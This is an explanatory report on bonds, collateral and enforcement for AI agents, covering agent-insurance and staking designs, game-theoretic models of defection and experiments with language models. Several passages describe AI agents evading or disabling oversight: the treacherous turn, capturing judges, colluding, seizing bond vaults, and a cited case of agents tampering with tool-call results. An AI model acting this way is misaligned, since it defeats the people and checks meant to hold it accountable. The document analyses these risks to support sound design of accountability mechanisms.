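# Defection that disables the enforcer of a bond

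## What a bond is and what collecting it takes

A bond, also called collateral or a stake, is an asset that an agent pledges as a guarantee of good conduct and loses if it misbehaves. The agent is whoever promises the good conduct, such as a builder, a bank clerk, a provincial governor or a piece of software. Suppose an agent posts a bond of 100 with a court and could gain 30 by cheating its client. The court returns the bond if the agent stays honest and keeps it if the agent cheats, so cheating would leave the agent 70 worse off than honesty would. The agent therefore does not cheat, and the court never has to take the bond.

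Bonds are an ordinary device. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for insuring the work of AI agents, is modeled on performance bonds for building contractors and bid bonds in government procurement. In both cases, an insurer or surety company guarantees the money.

An agent defects when it breaks the terms on which it posted the bond. Forfeiture is the taking or destruction of the bond after a defection. The enforcer is whoever must detect the defection, judge it and carry out the forfeiture. It may be a court, an employer, a body of voters or a computer program, and often several parties share the job.

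A bond deters cheating if the expected loss from cheating exceeds the gain. This condition is p × B > G, where B is the bond, G is the gain and p is the chance that cheating leads to forfeiture. With a bond of 100 and a gain of 30, any p above 0.3 is enough. If p is only 0.2, a bond of more than 150 restores the deterrent. Requiring a larger bond is the standard remedy for a low p, and it is a good one in most ordinary settings.

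Detection is a large subject, so the rest of this report covers only breaches that the enforcer learns of, except where measured detection rates are discussed. A bond of 31 should then deter a gain of 30, provided the enforcer can collect the bond.

### The steps of collection

Taking a bond sounds like a single act, but it has at least five parts:

1. Someone notices the breach.
2. Someone with the authority to decide judges that it was a breach.
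3. The enforcer still holds the bond, or can still reach it.
4. Someone carries out the taking.
5. The taking sticks, so that no appeal, reversal or counter-seizure returns the bond to the agent.

The enforcer must complete all five steps to collect the bond, so the agent escapes the penalty if any one of them fails. A landlord who discovers a ruined floor a week after returning the deposit has completed the first step but failed at the third. A court that rules against a contractor whose money has already gone abroad has a judgment but nothing to collect.

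Chance failures do limited damage. If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work about 77% of the time. A bond of 100 then still carries an expected loss of 77 against a gain of 30, and a somewhat larger bond makes up the difference. But if the act that brings the agent its gain also breaks one of the steps, the chance of collection may fall to nearly zero in exactly the situation the bond exists for. If it falls to zero, the expected loss is also zero, however large the bond B is.

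### Bonds for AI agents

Many recent proposals for bonding AI agents put the money on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single one can rewrite it.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to rules fixed in its code. It has no access to events outside its ledger, so it depends on a mechanism called an oracle to report them. Those reports can determine whether an agent loses its bond. Slashing is the automatic confiscation of staked cryptocurrency from a participant that has provably broken a blockchain's rules. A governance token gives its holder votes over a program's rules or funds, usually in proportion to the number of tokens held.

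Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) designed and built one such bond, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The provider (the company that runs the AI agent) registers a promise that a computer can check, for example that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a given list. It then deposits a reserve in a smart contract. In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and each proven breach pays the user 0.1 ether. While the agent works, a recorder in the surrounding software logs its tool calls and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the log after every entry, so later tampering with those entries can be detected.

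A user who spots a breach files a claim and posts a small bond of their own, which discourages baseless claims. The provider then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log does not arrive or does not match the fingerprints, the verifier rules for the user. The contract, which holds the reserve, then pays out of it, and the blockchain makes the payment final. The reserve is the provider's money, so the AI agent itself loses nothing, and any deterrence has to work through the company that builds and supervises it.

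Their tests also show that it is generous to assume certain detection. Across three benchmarks, the checks flagged 451 of the 709 runs that contained violations (63.6%). The figure rose to 79.8% when they changed the surrounding software to record things like user consent in structured form. The original checks did best on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant malicious instructions for the agent to find. They caught about 93% of the 427 runs there, but only 52 of the 282 runs (18%) in the customer-service and office tasks that make up the rest. At that rate, the bond of 100 in the opening example carries an expected loss of only 18, so deterring a gain of 30 would take a bond of more than 160.

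*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a different division of work, in which the operator of the AI agent posts a bond in a vault. After a failure, such as the agent deleting too much from a database, the system first tries to restore the data, and only the remaining loss becomes a claim. An "optimistic" oracle handles the clear cases, and arbitrators handle the unclear ones. The oracle treats a claim as true unless somebody disputes it within a set period and backs the dispute with money.

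The system therefore relies on watchers who look for false claims for profit. A watcher wins the claimant's bond if the dispute succeeds and loses its own if the dispute fails. With equal bonds and free inspection, disputing pays only when the claim is more likely false than true; if inspection costs a fifth of the bond, the threshold rises to 60%. In the paper's simulation of inflated claims with no watcher present, losses came to 18,853 units, against 3,782 in the undisturbed case. The claimants had posted bonds in that run too, but there was no watcher to collect them.

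In the same simulations, an escrow account managed by one company, with the same payout rule, left exactly the same uncompensated loss as the blockchain version. The case for the blockchain rests on the fourth step. A company that holds the money itself can lose the dispute and refuse to pay, whereas the vault pays without the company's cooperation. The loss figures neither support nor undermine this argument, because it concerns who controls the funds.

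Escrow also appears in these proposals without a bond. In *ERC-8183*, a draft Ethereum standard for hiring AI agents (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the client locks up the payment until an evaluator approves the work. A provider that cheats and fails the evaluation loses only its fee, because it has pledged nothing of its own. The evaluator decides alone. *ERC-8183* warns that a malicious evaluator "can complete or reject arbitrarily", with no appeal, and suggests reputation or staking for high-value jobs.

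In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer who favours staked evaluators restates the ordinary condition that the loss "has to exceed the gain from corruption". That condition is right, but somebody must also notice the evaluator's corruption, judge it and take the evaluator's stake, so all five steps must be repeated for the evaluator. *ERC-8004*, a related draft for agent identity and reputation (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), leaves slashing to whatever outside protocol does the checking.

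### Defections that disable the enforcer

A disabling defection is a single defection that, if it succeeds, also ends the enforcer's power to collect the bond. Concealment leaves that power in place. A court may still discover an embezzler who keeps false books, so the bond retains some of its force. If the embezzler has bribed the only judge, the bond can't be collected even if the theft becomes public. The size of the bond needed to deter a disabling defection depends on the chance that the attempt succeeds as well as on the size of the gain.

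This can happen in four ways: the relationship ends, the agent captures the judge, the number of defaults overwhelms the enforcer, or the agent defeats the enforcer outright.

The ending of a relationship fits the definition most loosely, since the bond becomes uncollectible largely through the passage of time. Still, the agent chooses when to defect, and it can choose a time when the bond can no longer be collected. In the design of Hua and colleagues, a provider can retire a promise and, after thirty days, withdraw whatever remains in the reserve if no claim is open. Users have at most the same thirty days to file, so a breach discovered on day 31 is too late to claim for. The provider can also empty the reserve early if it finds a reliable way to make its own agent misbehave. It can do so in sessions where it plays the user, and collect the payouts before any real customer files a claim.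 Hua and colleagues acknowledge this "one-shot attack" and say the provider would lose its reputation.

Whether that cost is enough depends on how easily the provider can start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between defecting and staying honest for an agent that customers entrust with a volume of business v. If the agent defects, it takes a share θ of v, loses stake worth a share κ of v to slashing, and pays a cost R to re-enter the market with a new or damaged identity, so its immediate payoff is (θ − κ)v − R. If it stays honest, it earns a fee f on the volume, minus the cost of providing good service and tying up the stake.

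Suppose an agent handles a volume of 100, could steal half of it, has a stake of 20, and earns a 5% fee. Ignoring smaller costs, theft nets 30 after the stake is lost, and honesty nets 5, so the future business that theft would destroy must be worth at least 25 to keep the agent honest. A good reputation makes future business more valuable, which discourages theft, but it also increases the amount the agent can steal today. This model assumes that theft always leads to slashing. If the agent could steal and also save its stake, theft would net 50, and future business would have to be worth at least 45.

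An agent captures the judge when it gains control of whoever or whatever decides the case. Under *ERC-8183*, the evaluator is a single blockchain address, so an agent that steals or buys the key can approve its own work. Spreading the decision over several parties helps only while they remain independent. In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, colluding watchers captured half of the dispute votes, and the false-rejection rate reached 58%.

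Some designs concentrate the power further. *AI-Governed Agent Architecture for Web-Trustworthy Tokenization of Alternative Assets* (Borjigin, Zhou and He, 2025) describes a system in which software agents stake tokens and a supervising AI can slash those stakes and freeze assets through a governance contract. An attacker who controls the supervising AI would have the power both to judge violations and to enforce the penalties.

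An overwhelmed enforcer is honest and intact but has more defaults than it can process or cover. A reserve of 1 ether funds ten payouts of 0.1 ether. The eleventh claimant must wait until somebody adds money, and the provider loses nothing more from the bond for the eleventh breach. Bindschaedler and colleagues set the bond at ten times the largest single payout. In their simulation, bursts of eight simultaneous failures produced no shortfall, but bursts of sixteen did. That margin is adequate for independent accidents, but failures are harder to cover when copies of one program all receive the same bad input or when agents agree to defect on the same day.

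The last route is defeat, as when an army overthrows the ruler who holds its pay or an attacker takes over the ledger that records the bond. Writers on AI safety call it a treacherous turn when an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to win. The designs for AI agents mostly exclude defeat by assumption. Hua and colleagues assume that the ledger is live and correct and that the agent cannot alter its recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues put failures of the blockchain itself outside their scope.

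These assumptions are reasonable for an email assistant but less safe for agents that can break into computer systems. Hua and colleagues themselves cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research into an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned. Tampering with evidence in this way falls far short of breaking a blockchain, but the verifier relies on evidence. An attacker also does not always need to break a blockchain. In the sample code that Crapis and colleagues supply, an administrator can replace the escrow program with a new version, so anyone who obtains the administrator's key can rewrite the terms on which it holds the money.

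Silencing the enforcer may also be enough to prevent a bond from being collected. In the insurance design of Hua and colleagues, a provider that sends no log loses the case, which is a sensible default. But if the verifier sends no verdict, the provider benefits. After ten days the user may withdraw the claim, and the money set aside for it returns to the provider's reserve. If the user refuses to withdraw, the open claim stops the provider from emptying the reserve, but the money stays frozen because only a working verifier can award it to the user.

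## How large a bond must be when defection can disable the collector

If an agent cooperates, it keeps its position and eventually gets its bond back. If it attacks the enforcer, it may win a prize and keep its bond, or fail and lose both its position and its bond. The model below, which is original to this report and deliberately simple, gives the size of bond that makes cooperation the better choice.

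### The required bond

The model has four quantities:

- B is the bond.
- V, the continuation value, is what the agent expects from continued cooperation, not counting the return of its bond.
- W, the prize, is what the agent gains if the disabling defection succeeds, not counting the bond it keeps.
- q, the disabling probability, is the chance that the attempt succeeds.

An agent that cooperates ends up with V + B. An agent that defects ends up with W + B if it succeeds and with nothing if it fails, so defecting is worth q(W + B) on average. The bond therefore deters defection if

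V + B ≥ q(W + B).

Collecting the terms in B gives (1 − q)B ≥ qW − V, and dividing by 1 − q gives the required bond:

B ≥ (qW − V) / (1 − q).

If the expected prize qW is no larger than V, the agent has no reason to defect even without a bond. Suppose the prize is 100 and the continuation value is 5.

| Chance of success (q) | Expected prize (qW) | Deterrence per unit of bond (1 − q) | Required bond |
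|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 850 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 9,400 |

In the row for q = 0.5, a bond of 90 makes cooperation and defection equally valuable. Cooperation is worth 95, and defection offers a 50% chance of 190, which is also worth 95 on average.

Between q = 0.1 and q = 0.99, the expected prize grows about tenfold, while the required bond grows almost 1,700-fold. Most of that increase comes from the shrinking value of 1 − q. When q is high, small errors in estimating it therefore cause large errors in the bond. An enforcer that believes q is 0.9 will ask for 850, but if q is actually 0.95, the required bond is 1,800.

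Solving the same condition for q gives the highest chance of success at which a given bond still deters:

q* = (V + B) / (W + B).

The agent defects when q exceeds q*. With no bond, q* is 0.05. A bond of 50 raises it to 0.37, a bond of 500 to 0.84, and a bond of 5,000 to 0.98. If the prize exceeds the continuation value, q* stays below 1, so no finite bond deters an agent that is certain to win.

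The formula closely resembles the usual condition for deterring hidden cheating. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for catching false reports in supply chains, requires a stake larger than (1 − p)g/p, where g is the gain from lying and p is the chance of detection. The two formulas are the same if q replaces 1 − p and V is zero. In practice, an enforcer can usually raise p by checking more often, but that does little against an agent that can disable the enforcer after being caught.

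Accomplices also change how large the bond must be. In *ECO/CPO-DAG*, liars who split a fixed gain are each easier to deter because each has less to win. Accomplices in a disabling defection also split the prize, but they may make success more likely. In the example, deterring an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding alone requires a bond of 90. If a partner takes half the prize and raises the chance to 90%, deterring them requires a bond of 400 from each.

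### Bonds compared with future pay

In the condition V + B ≥ q(W + B), raising the bond B by one unit makes cooperation worth one unit more, but it also makes defection worth q more, because a successful defector keeps the bond. The extra unit therefore raises the advantage of cooperating by 1 − q, whereas an extra unit of V, which appears only on the left side, raises it by a full unit.

An agent that tries to overthrow its employer loses its future pay whether the attempt succeeds or fails, because success leaves no employer to pay it. At q = 0.9, one unit of future pay therefore deters as much as ten units of bond. Raising future pay, V, from 5 to 15 reduces the required bond from 850 to 750.

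Published models of staking generally treat slashed stake and lost future rewards as equivalent. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, studies networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage. A provider that fails an audit loses stake and drops to a lower-paid tier. Qazi adds the slashed stake to the present value of the lost rewards. To deter cheating, this sum must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the increase in the chance of failing an audit that cheating causes, in the worst case.

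In one of his examples, the stake and future rewards must together reach 20. The stake cannot exceed 10, so future rewards have to supply the other 10. Future rewards can replace stake one for one because he assumes that the blockchain carries out both punishments automatically. If a cheating provider could escape the slashing half the time but still lost its higher pay, the stake of 10 would count as only 5, and future rewards would have to supply 15.

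*AME* (2026), a framework for crediting contributors in generative AI markets, multiplies both the stake and the lost future revenue by the chance of detection. This makes sense for hidden cheating, because an undetected cheater keeps both its stake and its customers. It does not fit an agent whose defection destroys the relationship its future revenue depends on.

Future pay has this advantage only if the agent believes it will receive the money and expects a successful defection to end the payments. An agent that expects to be replaced next month has little future pay to lose, even if its contract runs longer. An agent that seizes the account its employer pays it from may keep collecting the same income. In that case, a successful defector keeps its pay as well as its bond, so each unit of pay adds only 1 − q units of deterrence, the same as a unit of bond.

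Future pay is also expensive for whoever provides it. An honest agent gets its bond back, so the bond costs only the return the agent could have earned on the money elsewhere. If that cost is 4% over the life of the relationship, compensating the agent for a bond of 850 costs 34. Relying on pay alone at q = 0.9 would mean raising V from 5 to 90, which costs 85. Bonds remain cheaper until q reaches 0.96, if the agent has the money to post.

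If nobody compensates the agent for tying up its money, the cost of doing so makes honesty less attractive, as Gatta and colleagues show. In the example, at q = 0.9, a 4% cost reduces the deterrence per unit of bond from 0.1 to 0.06 and raises the required bond from 850 to about 1,417. Above q = 0.96, a larger bond makes defection more attractive, because an honest agent bears the cost of keeping its money locked up, while a defector that will probably disable the collector expects to recover its money at once.

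### The limit set by the agent's wealth

An agent cannot post more than it owns unless somebody else puts up the money. A party is called judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a party treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Someone with $30,000 responds to a possible $100,000 judgment as they would to a $30,000 one. In Shavell's model, parties who must pay for any harm they cause take no care if their assets are low enough, and they take more care as their assets grow.

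Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it was careless. Taking proper care then removes the liability, so even a party that could not pay for the whole harm may find care worthwhile. Similarly, a bond that the agent loses only after a breach has to exceed what the agent gains from the breach, which may be much less than the harm to the victim.

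A disabling defection removes much of this advantage, because the required bond can be many times the prize. For example, if an agent posts its entire wealth of 90 as a bond, the prize is 100, and the continuation value is 5, the agent is deterred only when q is 0.5 or less. At q = 0.9, its expected loss from the bond is 9 and its expected prize is 90, so the continuation value would have to be at least 81 to deter it.

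An agent that disables the enforcer can escape payment even if it is identified and rich. Writers on accident law usually discuss two other kinds of escape. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, from the judgment-proof one, who cannot pay, and point out that earlier authors had used the terms interchangeably.

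Minimum asset requirements are one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that they may exclude people with few assets who would have behaved well. This problem worsens quickly as q rises. In the example, a rule suited to q = 0.5 excludes everyone who owns less than 90, and one suited to q = 0.9 excludes everyone who owns less than 850.

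Compulsory insurance is another remedy. It works through premiums, which make the insured party pay for expected losses in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which considers insurance for frontier AI developers, explains that insurance does not put more of the party's assets at risk. The law has to require insurance because a judgment-proof party gains little from buying it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for liability that the party would never have borne.

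A premium is less effective against deliberate defection because the agent has already paid it by the time it decides whether to attack. The premium deters the attack only if the insurer can observe the preparations and raise the price or cancel the policy.

AI agents may own very little, and their owners have good reason to limit those assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps to hold the assets that AI agents use. It expects that people will not trust agents with unlimited access to their bank accounts, and favours limited liability for owners by default. If an A-corp holds $1,000, victims can normally recover at most $1,000 from it, even if its owner is a billionaire. This protects the owner from the agent's mistakes but also limits the bond the agent can post from its own assets.

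### The AgentCity inequality

A published design shows how these quantities enter an actual stake requirement. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe an economy of AI agents on a blockchain in which agents write the operating rules, software executes them and a panel of people judges violations. Their condition for deterring a single agent is:

detection probability × stake × share of the stake slashed > profit from defecting.

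To estimate the detection probability, they consider three agents that carry out the same task, with the result accepted if two agree. Each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude, and each honest one has a 50% chance of noticing a subtly falsified result. The chance of detection is 87.5% with no colluders and 75% with one. Detection is impossible with two or three, because the colluders then control the vote. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives an average of 80.5%.

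Because the design slashes a third of the stake, a task on which the agent could steal $100,000 requires a stake of $376,259. Slashing the whole stake would reduce the requirement to about $124,000. If the three agents all make the same mistakes, for example because they run on the same AI model, detection falls to 48% and the required stake rises to $631,145. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the much smaller stakes in their prototype deter only gains below about ten cents.

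The inequality has no term for the enforcer's survival. The closest is the roughly 4% chance that colluders form a majority, which Ruan and Zhang include in the average detection rate. That figure applies to agents assigned at random. If the defector can arrange for an accomplice to be among the three, detection drops to zero, and Ruan and Zhang note that no finite stake deters an attack the system cannot detect.

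They treat bribery of the human panel separately. In their example, each of seven adjudicators posts a stake of $14,286, and they estimate that bribing five would cost $71,430, or about 71% of the task's value. They conclude that bribery is unprofitable if the attacker expects to gain less than that. But the same example includes tasks on which an agent can steal the full $100,000. A panel that clears the agent may also save it from a slashing of about $124,000, so requiring a larger stake from the agent gives it more reason to bribe the panel.

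The estimated price of a bribe also assumes that corrupt adjudicators risk losing their stakes. The panel's rules require five of seven votes to slash an adjudicator, so once an attacker has bought five, the remaining two cannot slash them. The threat of slashing therefore depends on someone outside the panel, and Ruan and Zhang add a watchdog mechanism to guard against bribery.

Otherwise the design assumes that the enforcer survives. Its listed assumptions include a sound blockchain and enough adjudicators acting in good faith. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the system cannot stop abuse if the adjudicators are compromised and most of the working agents are hostile.

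A rough correction is to multiply the left side of their inequality by 1 − q, the chance that the enforcer survives the attack. The required stake then rises from $376,259 to about $753,000 at q = 0.5 and about $3.8 million at q = 0.9. Ruan and Zhang estimate that locking up the original stake for a day costs an honest agent about $103 if its capital costs 10% a year. At q = 0.9, the daily cost would be about $1,030. They worry that only well-funded operators could afford even the original stake.

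### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the agent cares only about average payoffs and decides once. An agent that dislikes risk is easier to deter, and an agent that can wait may defect when q is highest. The model also assumes that an agent that disables the enforcer always keeps its bond. If it could still lose the bond, each unit of bond would deter more than 1 − q units of gain from defection.

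Real attacks can also partly succeed. A thief who fails to disable the court loses the bond but may still hide some of the money. If the agent keeps an amount G after a failed attempt, the required bond rises by G. With q = 0.5 and G = 30, it rises from 90 to 120.

Finally, the model assumes a fixed prize, but in some systems the prize includes other agents' bonds. Suppose ten agents each post 90 in the same vault, and one of them has a 50% chance of taking control of it. Cooperation is still worth 95 to that agent, but a successful attack now yields the original prize of 100 plus the 900 in the vault, so attacking is worth 500 on average. Raising everyone's bond makes the problem worse, because each extra unit per agent adds one unit to the value of cooperating and five to the value of attacking. With ten equal bonds in one vault, larger bonds help only if the chance of a successful attack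 is below 10%.

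## Why a known last round undoes cooperation in earlier rounds

A client that repeatedly hires the same agent can punish cheating without a bond by refusing to hire the agent again. This threat works only while the agent has future work to lose. If both sides know which round is the last, the threat fails in that round, and the failure can spread back to the first. This reasoning is called backward induction. It starts with what a self-interested player would do at the last decision and uses that answer to work out the decision before it.

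### A ten-round example

Suppose an agent and a client both know that the agent will do exactly ten jobs for the client, one per round. An honest job is worth 2 to the agent, and cheating adds 3. The client always detects cheating and threatens never to rehire the agent if it cheats.

In round 10, no work remains for the client to withhold, so the agent gains 3 by cheating and loses nothing. It therefore cheats. In round 9, the client can threaten to withhold only round 10, which is worth 2. That is less than the 3 gained by cheating, so the agent cheats in round 9 too.

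The agent would also cheat in round 8. The client expects it to cheat in rounds 9 and 10 and will not hire it for them, whatever happens in round 8, so the agent has no future work to lose. If those two rounds were going to be honest, cheating in round 8 would cost the agent 4 in lost work, which is more than the gain of 3. The same argument applies in round 7, where future honest work would be worth 6, and in every earlier round back to the first, where it would be worth 18. A client that follows this reasoning never hires the agent, and the agent earns nothing instead of the 20 it could have made from ten honest jobs.

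*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the general result for a game in which a player can give up c to help somebody else. In the last round, helping yields −c and refusing yields 0, so the player refuses. In any earlier round, everyone will refuse later whatever happens now, so the player's current choice does not affect its later return. Helping still yields −c and refusing 0, so the player refuses again. The proof would fail if something made the player's later return depend on its present conduct.

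### Adding a bond

A bond can deter cheating even in the last round. Suppose the agent posts a bond of 4 and the client can take it after any round, including round 10. Cheating in round 10 then gains the agent 3 but loses it 4, so the agent stays honest. The threat of losing the bond is also enough to deter cheating in every earlier round, whatever the two sides expect to happen later.

Now suppose the client must return the bond before round 8. Rounds 8 to 10 become a three-round game without a bond, and cooperation fails there for the reasons already given. Cooperation still holds in rounds 1 to 7, even though the agent can foresee the breakdown in round 8, because it would lose at least 4 by cheating in any of those earlier rounds.

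The table shows what the agent loses by cheating in a given round. It cheats whenever the loss is less than 3.

| Round | No bond, if all later rounds were honest | No bond, after backward induction | Bond of 4 held to the end | Bond of 4 returned before round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 22 | 16 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

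A reputation is worth only the future business it will bring, so a breakdown in one round removes the reason to behave well in the round before. A bond is an existing asset. It fails when it can no longer be collected, and that failure does not spread to earlier rounds.

Holding the bond to the end also restores the threat of losing future work. Once the bond deters cheating in round 10, the agent can expect to be hired for that round, so cheating in round 9 would lose it 2 in future work as well as the bond. A bond of 4 posted only for rounds 9 and 10 would protect all ten rounds. In round 8 the agent would already be risking 4 in future work for a gain of 3, provided the client would dismiss a cheat, for example because it could easily hire someone else. A client that returns the bond before round 8 would therefore not have it in rounds 9 and 10, when it is needed.

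All this assumes the client discovers cheating at once. If discovery takes one round, a bond returned before round 8 no longer covers round 7, and a bond meant to cover round 10 must stay locked for a round after the work ends. In the insurance design of Hua and colleagues, the thirty-day wait before a provider can withdraw its reserve serves this purpose.

Future pay can lose its advantage over a bond as a known last round approaches, because the continuation value V falls to zero in that round while a collectable bond keeps its full value. Employers have the same problem with staff who are about to retire, and pensions are one response.

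### The chain-store paradox

Backward induction can also remove an enforcer's willingness to punish. In *The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978), a chain has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 and the competitor earns 1. If the competitor enters, the chain can either share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

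If a chain store faces one competitor in each of 20 towns, in sequence, and everyone knows which town is last, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. In town 20, there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain would share the market and the last competitor can enter safely. A price war in town 19 would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. The chain earns 40 by sharing the market in every town, although it would earn 85 if price wars in the first three towns deterred the other 17 competitors.

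Selten thought deterrence was the more plausible account of how people would behave. The paradox, as Trockel (1986) notes, is that the formal analysis of the game does not support this account. In the working-paper version, Selten (1974) connected the paradox to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. He concluded that a theory of human strategic behavior would have to allow for limited rationality. According to Kamiński's (2017) history of the idea, the chain-store game, similar games and the experimental evidence greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games.

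The chain in Selten's story loses 2 each time it punishes, so it needs a future benefit to make punishing worthwhile. A client that can keep a forfeited bond needs no such benefit. In the ten-round example, it gains 4 by punishing the agent in round 10, so it has a reason to collect the bond even then, but also a reason to make false accusations.

### Ways to restore cooperation

Cooperation can survive without a bond if one of the assumptions behind the induction is false. The simplest change is to leave the end uncertain. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ that another will follow. The agent can then expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds, each worth 2, so it stays honest if

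2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 3,

which means δ must be at least 0.6. At δ = 0.75 it expects three more rounds, worth 6, and stays honest. At δ = 0.5 it expects only one more, worth 2, and cheats. No round is known to be the last, so the induction has nowhere to start. A firm upper limit brings the problem back. If the work might stop at any time but will certainly stop by round 10, then an agent that reaches round 10 knows it is the last.

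Benoit and Krishna, in *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985), found a way to sustain cooperation even when every player knows which round is last. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect. Other games have several, and players may strongly prefer some to others.

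Suppose round 10 is a different kind of job with two equilibria, worth 5 and 1 to the agent. If the parties settle on the better one only after an honest round 9, an agent who cheats in round 9 gains 3 in that round but loses 4 in round 10. The threat of the worse equilibrium is credible because neither side can improve on it by acting alone. The threat is less reliable if that equilibrium is also worse for the client, since both sides would then be tempted to ignore the cheating and choose the better one.

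A third way to preserve cooperation relies on players being unsure what kind of partner they face. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) assumes a small chance that a player is committed to cooperating for as long as its partner does. A selfish player may then do best to imitate a committed one until near the end. The number of rounds affected by defection stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is.

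In the ten-round example, suppose the client thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent never cheats. The client gains 1 from an honest job and loses 1 from a dishonest one, so it hires the agent as long as it thinks honesty is more likely than not. A selfish agent should behave well for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth. Cheating in round 9 would bring it an extra 3, but it would then lose the round 10 job, where it can collect 5 by cheating. The client understands this and still hires the agent in round 10, because both kinds of agent are honest for the first nine rounds and its estimate therefore stays at 60%, above the 50% it needs.

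In 1982, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts published similar models to explain why a chain store might fight early competitors. Rosenthal had suggested more broadly in 1981 that players should assign a probability to every later choice in the game and reason backward from those probabilities. If an agent thinks the client will probably keep hiring it, the agent has something to lose in round 1, even if a perfectly rational client would not hire it at all.

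This kind of doubt sustains cooperation in the early rounds but does not prevent defection in the last one. This limitation matters more when an agent can choose which round will be the last.

### Experiments with people

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 people play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new anonymous opponent. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. As they gained more experience, they tended to defect earlier.

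Twenty-five games are too few to show whether this process would eventually reach round 1. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) describes a much longer test, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds for several days and then stabilized. About 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, even though the majority exploited them. Players earned 84% of the greatest possible joint payoff, according to a summary on Decision Science News. Simulations suggested that cooperation would have unraveled without enough of these resilient players.

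Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with a new experiment that varied the payoffs and used games of four and eight rounds. The payoffs and the length of the game strongly affected how often people cooperated at the start, whereas backward induction predicts no cooperation in any of the games. With experience, players came to cooperate up to some threshold round and then defect, and the threshold gradually moved earlier. Average cooperation may still rise during this process, because people can also learn to start by cooperating, which helps to explain why earlier findings seemed inconsistent.

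A known last round reduces cooperation even when the expected length of the game stays the same. Dal Bó (2005) compared games with a fixed number of rounds to games that continued after each round with a stated probability. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated his design with six language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

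| Expected rounds | People, known end | People, uncertain end | Models, known end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 37.6 | 24.0 | 37.8 |

With four expected rounds, the models cooperated about as often as people, but the first row suggests they did so for different reasons. A game that continues with probability zero is a one-round game, and people treated the two descriptions alike. The models cooperated twice as often when told the chance of continuing was zero as when told there was one round. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time under the first wording and 37.5% under the second. The models seem to have responded more to the wording than to the incentive. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 made people more cooperative but had almost no effect on the models.

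### Experiments with language models

Zheng and colleagues report averages over whole games, so their results do not show what models do near the end. In later experiments, some models defect in the last round, some defect from the beginning, and some ignore the end.

Small language models mostly ignore a known last round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested models from the Qwen 2.5 family in a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players received 20 tokens a round, and each token put into a shared pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player, so a player always earned more by keeping tokens. People's contributions decline over such a game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models gave more when told that the game's end was indefinite, but they did not give less in a round announced as the last.

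Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, likewise found no consistent switch from cooperation to defection in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas among five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Cooperation instead broke down through early or intermittent defections. Reminding a reasoning model that the best choice for one round might not give the highest total score delayed its first defection.

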